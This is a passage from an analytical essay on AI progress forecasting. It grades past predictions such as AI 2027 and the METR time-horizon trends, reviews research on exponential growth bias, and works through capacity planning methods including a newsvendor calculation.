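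In mid-January, Cotra made her forecasts for all of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), her review of them, reports that her figure for the 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March. She also thought AI had disproved her forecast that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

### Spending, algorithms and revenue

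Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted the inputs to AI development. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared their forecasts with the assumptions in a 2023 model by Epoch AI. The table shows the efficiency figures converted to yearly factors.

| Input | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
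| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was below what Epoch AI thought companies had already spent in 2023. Actual spending grew even faster than Epoch AI assumed. It later estimated that the training cost of frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold (250%) a year since 2020. The tournament's forecast growth rates are averages up to 2050, so a few fast years don't strictly refute them, and nobody could sustain 3.5-fold growth for that long. But a planner who used them for the next three years would have budgeted for at most a 1.73-fold increase, while the trend gives a 43-fold increase.

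Some forecasters gave lower forecasts because they thought that the cost of the largest training runs had been stuck at around $10 million, that developers were running out of text to train on, or that easy funding for technology companies was ending. Those with higher forecasts pointed to competition between rich companies, which better describes the following years.

The question on algorithms was misleading. It concerned how much less computation developers would need to match AlexNet, an early image classifier. The computation needed had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, so the top of the experts' range only matched the past trend. Some participants argued that such a fast rate would revert to the mean. Most estimates of the rate for language models are much higher.

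The same proxy made a well-known earlier forecast less accurate. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated how much computation general AI would need and when someone would pay for it. Tom Davidson's 2023 update moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, draws on a report card that compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. According to a passage quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of AlexNet.

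Revenue forecasts were also too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to the end-of-2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts their revenue at $100 billion a year by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

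### Schrittwieser's trend lines

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, based his forecast on extending the trends in METR's time horizon and in GDPval, an OpenAI test in which graders compare AI work with professionals' work without knowing which is which. GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to PPC Land, Schrittwieser predicted that AI systems would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts in many industries before the end of 2026, and that AI systems would often outperform experts by 2027.

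Schrittwieser's first prediction implied a doubling time of six months, since going from GPT-5's first measured time horizon of 137 minutes to eight hours takes 1.8 doublings. By METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That makes the prediction correct almost five months early and, if anything, too cautious, although the estimate's confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours.

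That result is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, METR's best measurement by May was still under half a working day. PPC Land gives no success rate for the prediction, so a supporter can score it at 50% and a critic at 80%. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, averaging about 3 on a 16-point messiness scale where ordinary software engineering rates 7 or 8. Schrittwieser forecast METR's series well, but "a full working day" suggests much more than the series measures.

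The prediction about experts is harder to score because it doesn't specify how many industries count or how often the AI has to outperform the experts. Schrittwieser's method is close to the naive baseline. It predicted time horizons more accurately than most of the LEAP panel, who had later information, which suggests that many panellists would have done better by simply extrapolating the trend.

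### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. It includes many numbers that readers can check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace.

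Their overall figure was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July as more data came in. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%.

These grades depend on choices made after the event. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A strict scorer would use the published curve because readers saw that one in April 2025.

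The blog Second Thoughts objects that the overall figure mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. Uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of this shortfall to the scenario starting from too high a level, as they have since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. A reply on the blog adds that AI companies' revenue has since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion in September 2026, against a predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

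*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable, finding progress about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Naam, the most critical reviewer, compares the scenario with work inside OpenAI and finds that the length of task the company's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicts.

A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for general AI, and that their median dates were later. They therefore expected progress to be slower than in the scenario more often than not. Few readers scored it that way, partly because of the title.

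### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since revised its dates four times. The milestones differ slightly, so the dates are not all comparable:

- December 2025: *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help researchers less before that point.
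- April 2026: the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- August 2026: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the dates slightly. They began to use coding uplift and revenue alongside time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.
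- November 2026: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather do without human researchers than without AI.

The November revision came five days after METR's study of Anthropic and relies most heavily on it. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates (about twice the old pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI) that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. This effect, known as uplift, was now five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, although it had been that scenario's worst prediction nine months earlier.

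They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth of self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
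| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use the same METR estimate or figures from Anthropic. In the last row, the model gave the observed speed-up a very low probability, so the runs that match it have unusual settings. If the model's structure is wrong, rather than its settings, those runs are a poor guide to future progress. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusion, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly.

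The blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying in public. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

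### General AI and the wording of questions

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive haven't moved in step with benchmark results. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines were popular in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Forecasters grew sceptical of them during 2025, and many experts swung back towards them in early 2026. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% over roughly the period when forecasters were growing more sceptical.

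Both can be reasonable, because a question about general AI requires many abilities at once. Suppose general AI needs ten abilities, each with an independent 90% chance of existing by 2030. The chance of having all ten is 35%. If AI masters one of them, such as mathematics, years early, the chance rises only to 39%, and slightly worse news about the other nine would cancel the gain. In reality the abilities are related, so early success in one should raise the chance by more than this, but the date still depends mostly on whichever ability comes last.

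Forecasters' definitions also differ widely. The LEAP panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the panel's median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 is for automating AI research only.

The 2022 tournament shows how much forecasts from the same people can depend on the form of the question. Hadshar put the participants' forecasts of spending and algorithms into Epoch AI's model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Participants may have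 doubted the model, or they may have thought that very capable AI wouldn't make the economy grow that fast.

A LEAP question caused a different confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) argues that even the "slow" scenario came close to general AI. The percentages are also easy to misread as probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that progress will fall between slow and moderate might still answer 50% for each. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

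AI companies' forecasts are often even vaguer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to make this forecast testable before giving reasons to doubt it. Todd is more generous to company leaders in general. He finds that advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

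### Selection and shared evidence

People remember forecasts that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Kokotajlo's reputation comes partly from his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical claims mostly held up, including chatbots that develop into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, while its political and cultural claims mostly didn't. If 200 people had written such scenarios and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, about four would seem skilled. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing a forecaster first and scoring their later forecasts. Kokotajlo already had his reputation when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, so its mixed grade is better evidence of his skill than the earlier success.

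Forecasters who score themselves also choose which predictions to revisit and when. Todd published his review after 18 months of fast progress, when low forecasts looked worst. If he had published it after a slow year, different forecasts would have looked worst.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasters read each other's work. Steinhardt found that at least one participant in the 2022 tournament had cited his first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Zvi, and Cotra (in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) all responded to the same METR report, and none of them had seen the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

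If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 forecasters is about as good as averaging two independent ones. The errors in the low forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are probably correlated, because many people expected progress to fall back towards the pre-2024 trend and it didn't. Dozens of benchmark and revenue forecasts were too low, but together they provide little more than one observation of how long a fast trend lasts. If progress had slowed, the same people would have looked well calibrated, and those who extrapolated the fast trend would all have been wrong.

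## How people and organisations extend growth

Most of the benchmark and revenue forecasts that can now be checked were too low, although the forecasters usually had the past data. Psychologists have studied one source of such errors, exponential growth bias, in which people underestimate how fast a compounding quantity will grow, often because they treat its growth as linear. Many organisations also plan in a way that leads to low forecasts, sometimes for good reasons.

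### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on how people extend exponential growth in 1975. In a typical task, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants estimate its value five years later by intuition. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

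Wagenaar and Sagaria explained the answers with a model in which people do compound, but with too small a factor. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b each year, people multiply it by

α × e^(βb)

where α is usually close to 1 and β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the estimate for the index is about 400. A planner who repeated the last yearly gain of 93 would get 613, so unaided intuition can do worse than a linear plan. For a one-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months, the same values give about two hours after three years, even less than the linear plan's 3.1.

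Few people rely on intuition alone when money is at stake. For this reason, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff gave 569 members of a US household panel a week to answer questions at home with any tools they liked. They paid up to 80 cents for an accurate answer. One question asked what fixed sum would match $100 that grows by 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but someone who ignores compounding gets $300.

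From ten such questions, Levy and Tasoff estimated each person's accuracy a, using this formula for the growth factor the person perceives at an interest rate i over T periods:

(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

A person with an a of 1 compounds correctly, and a person with an a of 0 treats growth as linear. About a third of the subjects had an a of 0, and 96% had an a below 1. A person with the average a of 0.54 would expect the $100 to grow to about $378.

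The most common answer was still the exactly correct one, probably because many subjects used a calculator. Three-quarters made no mistake over a single period, so people can be right about next year but far too low about the year after. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education, so senior staff are not necessarily more accurate.

The bias is associated with worse financial outcomes. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used US surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. By this measure, 98% of people underestimated the rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved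 less. Levy and Tasoff note that the question also tests other arithmetic and depends on what people believe about typical rates. In their own data, people who compounded correctly had 55–90% more savings than fully biased people with similar income and education. Neither study shows that the bias caused these differences.

### Wording, charts and training

The way a growth rate is stated strongly affects people's estimates. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group that an epidemic was growing by 26% a day and another that it was doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The correct number of cases at the end was about a million.

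| Question | Share biased, told daily growth | Share biased, told doubling time | Median answer, told daily growth | Median answer, told doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day (true answer about 13,000) | 65% | 41% | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day (about 1 million) | 90% | 67% | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth from 26% to 9% (about 985,000) | 94% | 87% | 8,600 | 82,000 |

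Doubling times helped least with the last question, about the effect of a change in the growth rate. This is a concern for AI planning, where the main dispute is often whether a quantity doubles every four months or every seven. People who hear both doubling times will probably still underestimate the gap between the two forecasts.

In Levy and Tasoff's model, people make larger errors when growth is quoted over shorter periods, because more of the growth then comes from compounding. Their example is a British payday lender that advertised "1 percent per day", which compounds to 3,778% a year. Similarly, a quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 19% a month. Multiplying the monthly rate by twelve gives about 227% a year, but the true growth is 700%. A three-year plan should therefore state the growth factor over three years.

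Inverting the series also helps, for example by showing dollars per task instead of tasks per dollar. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series, with 30 seconds for each. The students who predicted a value had a median β of 0.54 to 0.65, about three times the usual figure for rising series. Others estimated when the series would reach a given level and did better still. Three-quarters of them were at most two years late on a date five years away. A manager may therefore get better answers by asking when agents will handle a full day's work than by asking how long a task they will handle in five years.

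The direction of the error is less predictable for falling quantities. A $100 price that halves every year falls to about $3 after five years, but the median values from Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment imply an estimate of about $9. Levy and Tasoff found the opposite error, with people underestimating the value of a shrinking asset. The tasks differed, as Timmers and Wagenaar showed Utrecht students a series of numbers, while Levy and Tasoff gave American subjects a percentage. These errors alone could therefore make a budget for AI services too high or too low.

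People forecast exponential growth more accurately on logarithmic charts. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended scatterplots. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. They underestimated less when the vertical axis was logarithmic, when the data had no noise and when they knew more mathematics. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extended 20 epidemic charts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They underestimated growth most on linear axes late in the epidemic, while their predictions on logarithmic axes were close to the correct values.

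A logarithmic axis can also mislead. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that either a linear or a logarithmic axis can strongly distort people's interpretation when it does not suit the context. Someone ordering servers needs to know how many, and a logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. It is safer to read the growth rate from a logarithmic chart and then list the resulting quantities in a table.

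Giving people a longer series does not seem to help them extrapolate exponential growth, according to Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. They argue that people misjudge the growth factor and then apply their estimate consistently. This explains why stating the doubling time helps, since people no longer have to estimate the growth factor themselves. But misjudging the growth factor cannot be the only error, because a third of Levy and Tasoff's subjects ignored compounding even though they were told the rate.

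The evidence on training is mixed. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Participants' guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* summarises follow-up studies in which participants who worked through the growth in short arithmetical steps were less biased and more supportive of social distancing.

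Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their subjects a graph of how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates, over any period the subject chose, but it made no difference. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetical errors, which a calculator can prevent, from conceptual errors, which it cannot. Their participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy, so people who need help may not ask for it. An organisation will probably gain more by calculating compound growth in a spreadsheet than by training staff to estimate it intuitively.

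### Bias or doubt?

Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas applied this research to AI and found in experiments that people tend to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, according to the university's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a popular essay, likewise argues that people wrongly infer from AI's modest abilities today that its future abilities will be modest too.

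Bias is harder to diagnose in AI forecasts than in laboratory experiments. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for predictions "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", so their questions had correct answers. An AI forecaster also has to judge whether something will stop the trend. Many real growth trends level off, so someone may have good reasons to give a low forecast. Ge and colleagues doubt that time horizons will keep growing exponentially, but they clearly understand compounding, since they prove theorems about it. The essay concedes that AI progress may plateau and that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than for the early spread of COVID-19.

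The two explanations are hard to separate in the AI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast this horizon for the end of 2026 and, separately, the year in which it would reach eight hours. The middle columns of the table extend each group's 2026 forecast by either a constant factor or a constant number of hours each month.

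| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Eight hours if growth compounds | Eight hours if growth is linear | Group's median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a linear extension of their own short-term forecast. The experts' date is later than that, and the public's is eight years later. Linear thinking alone can't explain these later dates. Either these groups expected a sharp slowdown, or they answered the second question without considering their answer to the first. The experts' medians imply a doubling time of about seven months until the end of 2026 and more than three years after that. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, though, so the table does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

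People don't always underestimate growth. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey respondents who did well on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated revenue also overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. If they were generally unable to imagine growth, all three forecasts should have been too low.

An organisation can separate bias from doubt by asking how large the quantity will be in three years if it keeps doubling every seven months, and then asking how likely it is to keep doubling at that rate. A spreadsheet can fix a wrong answer to the first question, but a low probability in answer to the second is a judgement that should be discussed in terms of chips, money and research ideas.

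### Linear planning methods

Organisations often plan linearly even when no one in them has misjudged a growth curve. The simplest method is to add an increment to last year's budget. Adding a small percentage usually leaves the budget even further behind a fast trend than adding a fixed sum does.

Straight-line regression underestimates compounding growth by even more than repeating last year's gain does, although it looks more rigorous. Suppose usage was 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in the past four years. Continued doubling would give 16 units next year and 64 in three years. Repeating last year's gain gives 12 and 20, while the best-fitting straight line gives 9.5 and 14.1 because it averages in the smaller gains of the early years. Including a longer history would make the line even flatter.

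A fixed multi-year requirement commits the buyer to today's specification or price. If a company signs a three-year contract at $1 million a year for a fixed level of AI performance, and the market price falls fivefold each year, it pays $3 million for what would cost $1.24 million bought year by year. The contract protects the company against shortages and price rises, but in this example that protection costs $1.76 million, more than the service itself.

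Product roadmaps can have the same fault when teams design around the present limits of AI. A team might spend a year building software that splits every job into one-hour pieces because agents fail at longer ones. If time horizons double every 131 days, agents will handle tasks about seven times as long by the time the product comes out, and much of that software may be unnecessary.

### The case for linear plans

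A planner who understands compounding growth can still prefer a linear plan, because most of what an organisation manages changes slowly. Office rents, salaries, legal duties and the number of customers in an established market rarely triple in a year, and a finance department that applied AI growth rates to them would waste far more than it saved. Even a company with fast-growing demand for AI can hire and train only a limited number of people at a time.

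Incremental budgets also make it easier to hold people to account. A manager who asks for 8% more than last year has to explain the increase, and colleagues can check the explanation against last year's spending. With an exponential forecast, the same manager could justify almost any request by slightly changing the doubling time. Vendors and project sponsors gain from optimistic forecasts, so requiring new evidence before giving anyone ten times last year's money is a reasonable defence against hype.

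Overestimating growth can also be harder to correct than underestimating it. If demand outgrows a linear plan, the organisation loses sales or makes customers wait, but it can usually expand later. If demand falls short of an exponential plan, the organisation may still owe years of payments for buildings and chips. This argument for linear plans is weak when competitors would take the missed customers for good.

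The error in a linear plan depends on the lead time, measured in doublings. The table assumes that the planner expects each future doubling time to bring the same gain as the last one, and that the quantity keeps compounding.

| Lead time, in doublings | Linear plan | Actual level | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1.13 | 1.19 | 5% |
| ½ | 1.25 | 1.41 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
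| 3 | 2.5 | 8 | 69% |

A linear two-year plan is close enough for a quantity that doubles every ten years, but if the quantity doubles every four months, even a linear one-year plan provides less than a third of what the organisation will need.

### Plans that missed

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is the usual example of an institution that underestimated compounding. Its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

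*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* attributes such errors to a failure to consider exponential growth, but the IEA's scenario was more cautious than even a linear plan. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2010, after installing about 17 that year. Repeating those 17 gigawatts every year would have given almost 280 by 2024, well above the IEA's figure. The scenario therefore implied that yearly installations would shrink.

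The IEA's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. In its main scenario, it assumed that governments would carry out their announced policies and add no new ones. Solar power then depended heavily on subsidies, so this assumption explains why the scenario was low. The defence doesn't help a company that used the scenario to decide how many solar panels to make, because it needed to know what governments and manufacturers would probably do.

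Anthropic's planners made a different mistake in early 2026. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, the French site Clubic reported in May. The plan already assumed steep compounding, so exponential growth bias in its simple form does not explain the error. Over a quarter, tenfold annual growth is 1.8-fold and 80-fold annual growth is threefold, so after three months demand was about two-thirds above plan.

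Replacing the tenfold rate with the 80-fold one would have been a worse mistake. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to an annualised 4.4-fold, less than half the rate in the original plan. A shortage of computing capacity may have caused some of the slowdown by limiting what the company could sell. Even so, annualising one quarter's growth is a poor basis for ordering equipment, because it raises any temporary surge to the fourth power.

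ChatGPT, by contrast, reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI had planned. User growth must slow eventually, and a billion people are already about an eighth of the world's population. Demand for computing power can keep compounding after that, because each user can ask for longer answers or run more agents. A capacity planner who forecasts only users could therefore overestimate their number and underestimate the computing power they need.

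### Ranges, reviews and triggers

Planners can allow for both kinds of error by forecasting a range of growth factors instead of a single path. The range should be symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If the best guess is tenfold growth and the planner thinks demand could differ from that by a factor of four in either direction, the range runs from 2.5-fold to 40-fold. A range of "tenfold, plus or minus eight" would run from twofold to 18-fold and leave out much of the risk of a shortage.

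Forecasters also need to average growth rates on a logarithmic scale. A company that grows eightfold one year and twofold the next has grown 16-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. The ordinary average of eight and two is five, but fivefold growth each year would give 25-fold growth in two years. Levy and Tasoff found this error in their experiment, where people overrated investments with fluctuating returns. It is one of the few effects of exponential growth bias that make forecasts too high.

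Levy and Tasoff cite research by Stango and Zinman on a US law that made lenders disclose annual interest rates. Where the authorities enforced the law, the gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed. An organisation could adopt a similar safeguard with little effort by requiring each multi-year plan to state the yearly growth factor it implies next to the factor over the past year. A plan that assumes 1.2-fold growth after a year of fivefold growth may be right, but its author would have to explain the slowdown.

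The review interval should depend on the doubling time. With a review every half doubling, even a linear plan falls only about 12% short before somebody corrects it. For a quantity that doubles every 131 days, that is a review about every two months, and for one that doubles every seven months, it is a review every three and a half months. Frequent reviews help only if the organisation can act on them. If new capacity takes a year to arrive, the relevant lead time is a year plus the time until the next review.

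For long deliveries, planners can set a trigger in advance, such as the share of existing capacity in use at which they will order more. If demand grows by a factor g a year and delivery takes L years, demand will reach full capacity on the day of delivery if they order when

share in use = g^(−L)

If use grows tenfold a year and new capacity takes six months to deliver, an organisation has to order more when only 32% of its capacity is in use. At fourfold growth it can wait until 50%, and at 1.2-fold growth until 91%. A manager used to slow growth would see 32% as a sign of overbuilding, so it helps to agree on the ordering threshold beforehand.

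Organisations also need triggers for slowing down. A company might cancel its next order if growth stays below threefold a year for two quarters in a row. Writing the trigger down early makes it harder for enthusiasts to explain away bad news, or for sceptics to demand cuts after one weak month. It should use several measurements, because a single AI benchmark result can be wrong by a factor of two.

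Staged commitments make such triggers useful. The company builds part of the capacity now and pays for the right to add more later, for example through an option on land, electricity or chips. This costs more per unit, but the company has better information when it decides whether to expand.

### A capacity decision

How much to build depends on what each kind of error costs. Operations researchers use the newsvendor rule, which takes its name from a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Let s be the cost of being one unit short and w the cost of having one unit too many. An extra unit saves s if demand turns out higher than the amount built and wastes w otherwise. It is worth adding units until the probability that demand is no higher than the amount built reaches

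s / (s + w)

Suppose a company thinks demand will most likely grow about tenfold in a year, in the sense that ten is the median. The logarithm of the growth factor follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a 90% range of 2.7-fold to 37-fold. Each missing unit, with one unit being today's demand, costs $7 million in lost business, and each idle unit costs $3 million. The ratio is 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7, so the company should build for the 70th percentile of demand. That percentile lies 0.524 standard deviations above the median:

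10 × e^(0.8 × 0.524) ≈ 15.2

The company should therefore build for about 15 times today's demand, although it sees only a 30% chance that demand will grow that much or more. The table compares this plan's average cost from shortages and idle capacity with that of other plans. The linear plan assumes that demand also grew tenfold last year, from 0.1 to 1 unit, and will grow by another 0.9 units.

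| Plan | Capacity built | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.9 | $83 million |
| Median forecast | 10 | $47 million |
| Newsvendor rule | 15.2 | $43 million |
| Twice the newsvendor amount (roughly) | 30 | $62 million |
| Extrapolating an 80-fold quarter | 80 | $200 million |

The linear plan costs almost twice as much as the best plan, but building for 80-fold growth costs nearly five times as much. The cost hardly changes between 10 and 15 units, so the company gains little by arguing over the exact percentile.

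The company would gain more by waiting, if it can. Suppose it needs the capacity only at the end of the year and can build it in six months, so it can wait six months before deciding. If half the variance is resolved by then, the standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and the average cost falls from $43 million to $30 million. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to about $13 million for the right to wait.

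The cost ratio matters more than small changes in the forecast. A company with a ratio of 0.3, for which idle capacity is the more expensive error, should build for 6.6-fold growth, while one with a ratio of 0.9, for which a shortage is more expensive, should build for 28-fold. Greater uncertainty would lead the first company to build less and the second to build more.

The same calculation can include doubts about the trend. If the company sees a 20% chance that demand will stall at around twice today's level and otherwise keeps its forecast, the 70th percentile falls from 15.2 to about 12.9. This justifies building somewhat less, but still far more than the linear plan's 1.9.

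The costs are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The rule treats s and w as fixed, but both depend on the rest of the industry. Emergency capacity will cost more if AI demand surges across the industry, and idle chips will resell for little if demand collapses, because competitors will be selling theirs too. A company with large debts should also build less than the rule recommends, because the rule minimises average cost and ignores the risk of bankruptcy.

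## Predicting which applications will become feasible

A company deciding what to build with AI may want to know when an agent could handle insurance claims, but no trend line gives that date. Time horizons and capability indices are averages over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly while individual tasks switch abruptly, one by one, from failure to success.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and AI systems learn to do two more of them every month. The average score rises by two points a month, and a forecaster can use this trend to predict how many more tasks systems will master within a year (about 24), but not which ones. METR's data look somewhat like this, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks of similar length.

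### From a trend to a date

An application is feasible only if AI can do the kind of task it involves, and AI's abilities vary widely from one kind to another. METR (2026) applied its time-horizon method to fields beyond software and found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. If computer use improves as fast as software work, with time horizons doubling every 131 days, it lags software by 23 to 29 months.

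Models can also do well on one task and poorly on another that sounds similar. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best models scored 93% on graduate-level science questions in 2025, compared with 81% for human experts. On a benchmark that involves replicating whole astrophysics papers, they scored below 20%. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

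The agent also has to be reliable enough. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar. And the price per task has to be less than the work is worth.

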